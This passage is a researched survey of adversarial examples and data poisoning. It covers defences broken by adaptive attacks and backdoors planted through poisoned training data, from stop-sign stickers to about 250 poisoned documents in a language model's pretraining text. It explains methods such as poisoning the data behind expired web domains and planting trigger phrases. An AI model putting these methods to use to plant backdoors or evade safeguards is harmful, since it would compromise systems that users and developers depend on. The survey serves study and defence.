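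In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified the original attack by dividing the scores by the temperature T again before calculating the gradient and making two other small changes. These changes raised the attack's success rate on distilled networks for MNIST digits from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 pixels changed on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels.

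A month later, Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks that always succeeded. To produce a randomly chosen wrong label, these attacks needed changes about 25% larger on distilled MNIST networks than on ordinary ones, and about 80% larger on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have had some effect, but far less than first reported. The fast gradient sign method still failed even with the scores divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

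### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues checked nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, for obfuscated gradients, a weakness in which a defence's design leaves attackers without a useful gradient. The nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none proved it. Seven of the defences owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

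They found three kinds of obfuscated gradient. In the first, which they call shattered, some part of the defence has no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although raising it to 0.56 would change the network's input. To get around this, the attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the rounding as usual to get the network's output but calculates the gradient as if the rounding returned its input unchanged. Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps.

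The second kind comes from randomness. If a defence resizes each image at random, a gradient calculated for one size may not suit the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The third kind occurs when a defence cleans each image through a long chain of calculations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through it. The attacker can also use BPDA here, or search only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

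These are the results for four of the seven defences:

| Defence | Images | Claimed accuracy under attack | Remeasured | Problem with the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Shattered |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of others | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Shattered and random |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Random |
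| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Vanishing |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, or training a network on attacked images, but the combination did worse than adversarial training alone because the network had learned to withstand a weak attack. The designers of random resizing, another defense, had considered an attack that averaged over more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

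Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence obfuscates its gradients: a single-step attack does better than one with many steps; an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it; an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images; random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses; and allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate. Researchers began treating a defence with none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list does not cover every case and cannot be a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might be incomplete.

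### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past all thirteen defences that they examined, each from one of three leading conferences. They needed no new techniques. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, except for the diverse ensemble, where the budget was about a third of that:

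| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Remeasured | Why the first figure was too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The network's output jumps after tiny changes, so the gradient at one point misleads the attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unnecessary logarithms in the code made the gradient unstable |
| Diverse ensemble of networks | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after ten small steps |
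| Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images | about 57% | 44% | The test averaged the results of failed attacks, not the gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the defence's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | The attack could reach its objective without changing the label |

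The ensemble's measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack's settings. Tripling the step size lowered it from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. With three attempts per image, it fell to 7%. The researchers then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and to zero after a few repetitions. The designers had tested the ensemble with several attacks, but three of them were so similar that if one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

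The k-Winners Take All defence was designed to make the gradient useless to attackers by introducing jumps in the network's output. Its evaluation also included adversarial examples transferred from another network, but these usually succeed less than half the time even against an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image.

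Some of the thirteen defences try to detect adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. One adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. This easily catches standard attacks, because PGD produces abnormally confident wrong answers and attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise reverses the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the input until the network gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. After they also made the scores match under noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71%.

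The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result does not show that every defence fails. But they chose them before knowing the results, and the designers of twelve confirmed the new figures. The attack on mixup inference reduced accuracy to about that of the same network without the defence. ME-Net without adversarial training kept 15% accuracy, and some of this robustness seemed real, because the underlying network alone was harder to fool than an ordinary one.

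Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as a fixed test because, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust.

### Training against the strongest attack available

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. One was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2014, but Madry and colleagues set the training up as a min-max problem:

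minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L the loss, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the designer looks for the weights that keep that loss lowest. In practice, the designer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the altered images. With seven steps of PGD, each update requires eight gradient calculations instead of one.

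On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the method of Madry and colleagues had an accuracy of 47% under attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 levels, and later attacks lowered it only to about 44%. The claim survived because it was modest and the method's designers had tested it with a strong attack. On unaltered images, the network got about 87% right, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. The other surviving defence, a variant called cascade adversarial training, had an accuracy of only about 15% when changes were limited to 4 levels, while the method of Madry and colleagues kept over 70%.

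Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because PGD may miss the worst change in both training and testing. If the training attack is too weak for the defence, adding the defence can make the network easier to fool. ME-Net's 32% was below the 40% or more that the same type of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained on small changes to every pixel may still be easy to fool by changing a few pixels a lot. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this narrow protection among the method's remaining limitations, along with lower accuracy on ordinary images and poor scaling to larger models.

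### A lower bound from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The defence adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks an ordinary network f to label the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If the network gives label A with a probability of at least p_A, and any other label with a probability of at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

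R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, R is 0.32.

The proof works because changing the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images. The clouds around the original and altered images overlap, so the network's answers on one limit what they can be on the other. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the noisy images labelled A from the rest. If 90% of the cloud lies on A's side, the centre is 1.28σ from the boundary, and any shorter move leaves more than half of the cloud on that side. A real network may not match this worst case, so the true safe distance may be longer. The proof holds for any f, so the network can be any size.

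Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate is wrong. Even if all the copies get the same label, the defender can only conclude that p_A is at least about 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. Increasing σ allows a larger radius, but the network makes more mistakes because the images are noisier.

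Certified accuracy at a budget is the share of test images that get the correct label and have an R at least as large as the budget. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images against changes with a length of up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about a third of one brightness level. On a small CIFAR-10 image, the R of 0.32 in the example allows an evenly spread change of about 1.5 levels per value, while changing every value by 8 levels produces a length of 1.74. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes certified radii as typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

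A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same under changes no longer than R, not that the label is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues as an attack on certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes that are longer than R but hard to notice, and the defence then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it will mislead a user who takes it to mean that the label is right.

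### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most defences have no certificate of robustness, so researchers wanted at least a standard way to test them. In 2020 Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses differences between class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 100, as distillation in effect did, makes no difference. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient and can succeed where the other three fail.

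In a large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original tests for almost every defence. But it is a fixed test, and Tramèr and colleagues note that it covered four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defences, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

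The leaderboard RobustBench ranks more than 120 image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for each image, because these can make attacks fail without making the network more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy alongside AutoAttack's. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, explains that this is meant to keep designers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

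*Initial Query*, a prompt for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the CIFAR-10 list with entries up to 2024. The top-ranked network classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 71.07% against changes of up to 8 levels. The top two networks were both trained with 50 million artificial images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000.

Bartoldson and colleagues raised the figure to about 74% in 2024. They had measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial images, and chose a more efficient combination. Their trend lines level off at about 90%, and even approaching that would take an impractical amount of computing. People did no better than 90% in a small test, because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. On ImageNet, a network published by Liu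 and colleagues in 2023 reached about 60% against changes of up to 4 levels, and about 79% on unaltered photographs.

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 percentage points since 2018, mostly because researchers scaled up adversarial training. But a network that labels 93% of ordinary images correctly still mislabels more than a quarter of them when an attacker makes changes that are hard to see, even with only ten classes to choose from.

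### Whether testing is getting harder

Researchers have usually needed little time to break a published defence. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) records every keystroke of an attack that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and describes this as a typical time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading venues that adaptive attacks had bypassed. The paper predicts that independent retesting will become rarer because large language models are expensive to run and current attacks on them are inefficient, which will leave fewer researchers with the resources or incentive to do it.

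*Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, adds that the problems have become harder to define. For an image classifier, a researcher can specify that no pixel value may change by more than 8 levels and that any wrong label counts as a successful attack. For systems that generate text, it is often unclear what counts as a small change or a harmful answer. Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks, and without agreed definitions it is harder to tell whether a new defence is better.

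*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that studies of new attacks often have methodological flaws too, which matters more now that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. It presents AttackBench, a common procedure for finding which implementations of an attack come closest to a model's true worst case. The choice of implementation is important because two programs for the same attack can give different results. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues found that the designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

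AI agents that can write adaptive attacks would reduce the need for human experts in testing defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well agents do this. Existing coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built one that works through the task in four steps, as a human attacker would. Their best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in the original research code. It had the necessary techniques, but the complicated code was its main difficulty. Coding agents have improved considerably since then, so current ones would probably do better.

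## 2017 to 2026: Targeted poisoning and backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

Indiscriminate poisoning is easy to notice. If tests show that a spam filter misses a quarter of all spam, its owner will look for the cause or stop using it. An attacker who wants the model to stay in use is therefore better off changing its behavior on only a few chosen inputs.

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can cause chosen errors in two main ways. Targeted poisoning makes the model mislabel one input picked in advance, such as a particular photograph. A backdoor makes the model mislabel any input that contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, which the attacker adds after training.

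Ordinary accuracy tests show almost no sign of either attack. Suppose the owner tests a model on 10,000 images and it gets 95% right. A targeted attack on one photograph changes this figure by at most 0.01 percentage points, and only if that photograph is in the test set. A model with a backdoor can still score 95% if none of the test images has the sticker, even if it gets every image with the sticker wrong. Defences that discard training examples for lowering accuracy fail for the same reason, as RONI did against focused attacks on SpamBayes.

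Targeted poisoning can also affect inputs that the attacker cannot change. Someone passing a staffed security desk can't wear strange glasses to confuse the face recognition system, but may be able to get a photograph into its training data.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network or downloads one already trained. The user chooses the network's structure and accepts the result if it does well enough on test images that the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer can do anything during training but cannot add a separate trigger detector, so the weights that classify ordinary images must also recognize the trigger.

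The trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label and trains the network on the originals and copies together. Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST digits, using a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and the networks gave at least 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel the label the attacker wanted. The attack worked with images containing the trigger making up 10% of the training data, which is a lot for an outsider to contribute but easy for someone who runs the training to add.

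They then trained networks on 8,612 images to find American traffic signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the networks to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

| Sticker used in training | Accuracy on all ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed-limit signs |
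| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, so the networks would pass the user's test. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, and a user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop without knowing its cause.

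Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Another version of the attack, meant to produce any wrong label, reduced accuracy on signs with the sticker to 1.3%.

Many users adapt a downloaded network to their own task through transfer learning, often retraining only the last few layers. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American network in this way to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, using only clean images. The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the sticker, while a network derived from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

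The attacker can strengthen the backdoor before handing over the network. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the American network that responded only to the sticker. When they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20, accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on signs without the sticker also fell, to 68.3%, which makes a stronger backdoor easier to notice.

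### One poisoned image with the right label

BadNets needs wrong labels, and anyone who looks through the training data will see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is a mistake. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image has the label that a person would give it, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the labelling and could put the images on the web for someone to collect.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with feature collisions. The early layers of an image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that uses only these features. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same features. If the attacker wants a particular photograph t of an aeroplane to count as a frog, the attacker starts with a photograph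 b of a frog and looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first part pulls the features towards those of the aeroplane, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the frog. β sets the balance between them. A person sees a frog and labels the image "frog". When the last layer learns to put this image on the frog side of its boundary, the aeroplane usually ends up on that side as well, because its features are almost the same.

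The attacker in this study knows the network and its weights but not the training data. This is plausible for transfer learning, since many people start from the same few public networks. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. They repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

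They point out that this perfect record is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. With many more images than weights, the layer might have left the poisoned image on the wrong side of the boundary.

The attack also depends on the network's features staying the same during retraining. When Shafahi and colleagues let all layers of a small CIFAR-10 network change, a single poisoned image failed. The early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned frog from the aeroplane, so the two no longer had similar features. To prevent this, the attacker made many poisoned images from different photographs and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. With 50 such images, about 0.1% of the training data, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about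 60% of the time. It did better on unusual targets, succeeding with 70% of the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. Even in these tests, the network started from weights already learned on clean data.

### Copying the target's effect on training

Poisoning is harder when the network starts from random weights and learns everything from the poisoned data. The attacker has no fixed features to collide with, and calculating how a poisoned image would affect all of training takes far too long for a large network.

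If labels did not matter, the attacker could just add the target to the training data with the wrong label. Each training step would then move the weights a little towards giving that label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, looked for correctly labelled images that move the weights in the same direction. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_p the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images. The attacker minimises

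1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This value is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a network has only two weights and g_t is (3, 4). If g_p is (0.3, 0.4), the value is 0, and every step that fits the poisoned images better also brings the network closer to mislabelling the target. If g_p is (4, −3), the value is 1, and a small step has no effect on the target.

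To make a network classify an otter as a dog, the attacker takes ordinary photographs of dogs and changes each pixel by a few brightness levels. The gradients should match throughout the victim's training, but the attacker cannot know what weights the victim's network will have at each step. Geiping and colleagues matched the gradients at one set of weights, taken from a network already trained on clean data, and found that the attack also worked on other networks. The attacker needs to know what type of network the victim uses, but not its starting weights or the order of its training images.

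Most people who train image networks randomly shift, crop and flip the images, which can disrupt the attack's precise changes to them. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, this lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91% when the attacker applied the same random shifts, crops and flips while computing the poison.

On ImageNet, the attack worked 80% of the time when the attacker changed 0.05% of the training images, or about 640, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, the best earlier attack of this kind, would have needed more than 500 days. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains networks without revealing how. With changes of up to 32 levels, the resulting network ranked the wrong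 label first in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them. They tested only one target there, so the result shows that the attack can work on the service but does not measure how often it succeeds.

Filters that remove unusual training examples did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images were spread out among the clean ones. An attacker can change one answer with less extreme examples than it takes to shift a whole boundary. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit each example's influence, did help. But getting the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

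### The same attacks under equal conditions

By 2020 researchers had published many targeted and backdoor attacks with high success rates, nearly all measured in different ways. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the original tests of four attacks as closely as they could, with 100 trials each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials. Convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded in 88%. The other two were backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled poisoned images. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 86% of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%.

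They then changed one condition at a time. Random cropping and flipping during training lowered the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. When the victim used a more common type of network, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18%. Flipping the target photograph horizontally reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, so an attacker who wants a particular car to go unnoticed would need to know exactly how it will appear on camera. Some of the "clean" images were also visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable image of a cat.

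Several of the attacks had been designed for transfer learning, but their original tests used overlapping data for the first training and the retraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues used separate data, allowed changes of at most 8 brightness levels, and poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which meant 25 for transfer learning and 500 for training from scratch. These are the success rates:

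| Attack | Original conditions | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
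| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Bullseye polytope is a later version of convex polytope. Only gradient matching had much success against networks trained from scratch. The figures of 1% to 3% in the last column may not be due to the attacks. An unpoisoned network that mislabels 9% of its test images, with errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, gives any particular wrong label to 1% of them.

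However, the ranking depends on the data. Against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Gradient matching also depends on knowing the victim's network. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the attack worked 45% of the time on the type of network they had used to compute the poison but only 8% of the time on VGG11, a different type. Computing the poison on several types of network at once raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%.

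The comparison shows that the earlier figures reflected the test conditions as much as the strength of the attacks. Poisoning can still do harm, since an attacker who knows the network can succeed 85% of the time in transfer learning.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the practice of stating the poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the data set, success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend. The relative ranking of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks also reversed. An attack that succeeds with 1% of a small data set may therefore do better or worse with 1% of a large one.

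### Captions and expired web addresses

All these attackers must get their images into the training data, which is easier when the data come from the web and nobody checks them. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis attacked networks that learn from images and the captions people posted with them. Contrastive learning trains the network to give an image and its caption similar features, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. The network can then classify a new image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. An attacker can post an image with a misleading caption, because there is no labelling step at which a person might notice the mistake.

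The experiments used two collections, of 3 million and 15 million captioned images. On the smaller one, 300 poisoned images, or 0.01%, were enough to plant a backdoor, and three were enough to change how the network classified one chosen image. None of the poisoned networks had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, examined whether an outsider could alter that much of a large collection. Such collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Even if the person who made the list checked the images, later users receive whatever the current owners of those addresses have put there. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different images under the old captions.

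Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image collections. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They looked for signs that someone was already doing this and found none. If a collection's maker publishes a checksum for each image, users can detect changed images, but they will also have to discard images that someone has merely resized.

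### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Language models learn from even larger collections. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. In effect it is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

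Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so this attacker would have to write more as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

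They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they trained separate versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

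The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and between 400 and 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers let it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

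Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than ordinary text. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

The attack succeeded on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The effect appeared at about the same point in training for all sizes, after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

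Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. The researchers trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to do the same, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In each case the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

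The number is constant only if other conditions stay the same. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made the training steps 16 times larger. The step size therefore mattered more than a hundredfold difference in the amount of clean data. The models also needed more examples when many of the examples were in the same training step.

### Count against percentage

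Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if success depended on the percentage of training data poisoned. The third column shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents become. The fourth gives the number needed if every model required the share that was enough for the smallest one, and the last gives the number needed at the 0.1% share used in earlier studies.

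| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents for a share of 0.0035% | Documents for a share of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |

One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take an organised effort. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, larger models are also easier to poison in practice, because their developers collect text from more places. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 study of web-scale data, which estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than a few hundred documents.

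This seems to conflict with the work on indiscriminate poisoning, where the share of training data that is poisoned determines how much damage an attacker can do. Kearns and Li's bound and the limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector are both expressed in terms of that share. The difference probably arises because clean data counteract an indiscriminate attack but not a backdoor, whose trigger they never contain.

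SpamBayes shows both cases. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails raised the score of a word found in some legitimate mail to 0.68. With ten times as much clean mail, they would raise it only to 0.23. But a word that occurs in no clean email scores above 0.99 after the attack, however much clean mail there is. A trigger phrase is like that word. This is only an analogy, because a neural network is much more complicated than SpamBayes, and clean training can still weaken a backdoor indirectly by changing weights that it depends on.

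*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits this explanation. It measures how much random corruption of the training text raises a language model's perplexity on clean text, and finds that the damage follows an approximate power law in the share of corrupted text. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a share 100 times smaller would do a tenth of the damage. The exponent depends on the model and on how long it has trained. The study did not measure backdoors, so it doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. It seems best to measure an attacker's budget as a number of poisoned documents when the goal is a backdoor, and as a share of the training text when the goal is general damage.

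The 250-document result has other limitations. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones might need more examples. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a developer who filters web text for quality might remove pages of mostly random tokens.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

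Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because the 72 models had only been pretrained and models are not normally deployed in that state. When they used clean text to continue training the model whose backdoor made it switch to German, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

They also simulated the safety training a developer would do next, using German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples lowered the success rate below 30%. On the public model, it fell almost to zero. But this training taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour, which is easier when the developer knows what to correct.

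Safety training regularly covers harmful requests, so it may remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with them but miss one that does something unexpected. The limited evidence is consistent with this. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues of models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning, while most of those that made the model answer harmful requests did not.

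*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and poisoning 90 of them (2%) gave a success rate of over 90%. In a test with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the researchers then trained the model on clean preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked). This deactivated the backdoor, and the model's answers scored about the same with and without the trigger. The study was designed to examine attackers who can also poison the preference data, for whom this later training would be less of an obstacle.

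Poison can also work without a trigger, by making a model favour one thing over another. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this with text placed in public discussions. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 73.9% when it made up 0.1%. After clean instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

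*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found the opposite for a backdoor in an agent that turns requests into computer commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A design based on declarations planted a backdoor that survived all the later training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, while one based on demonstrations produced a much weaker backdoor. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association.

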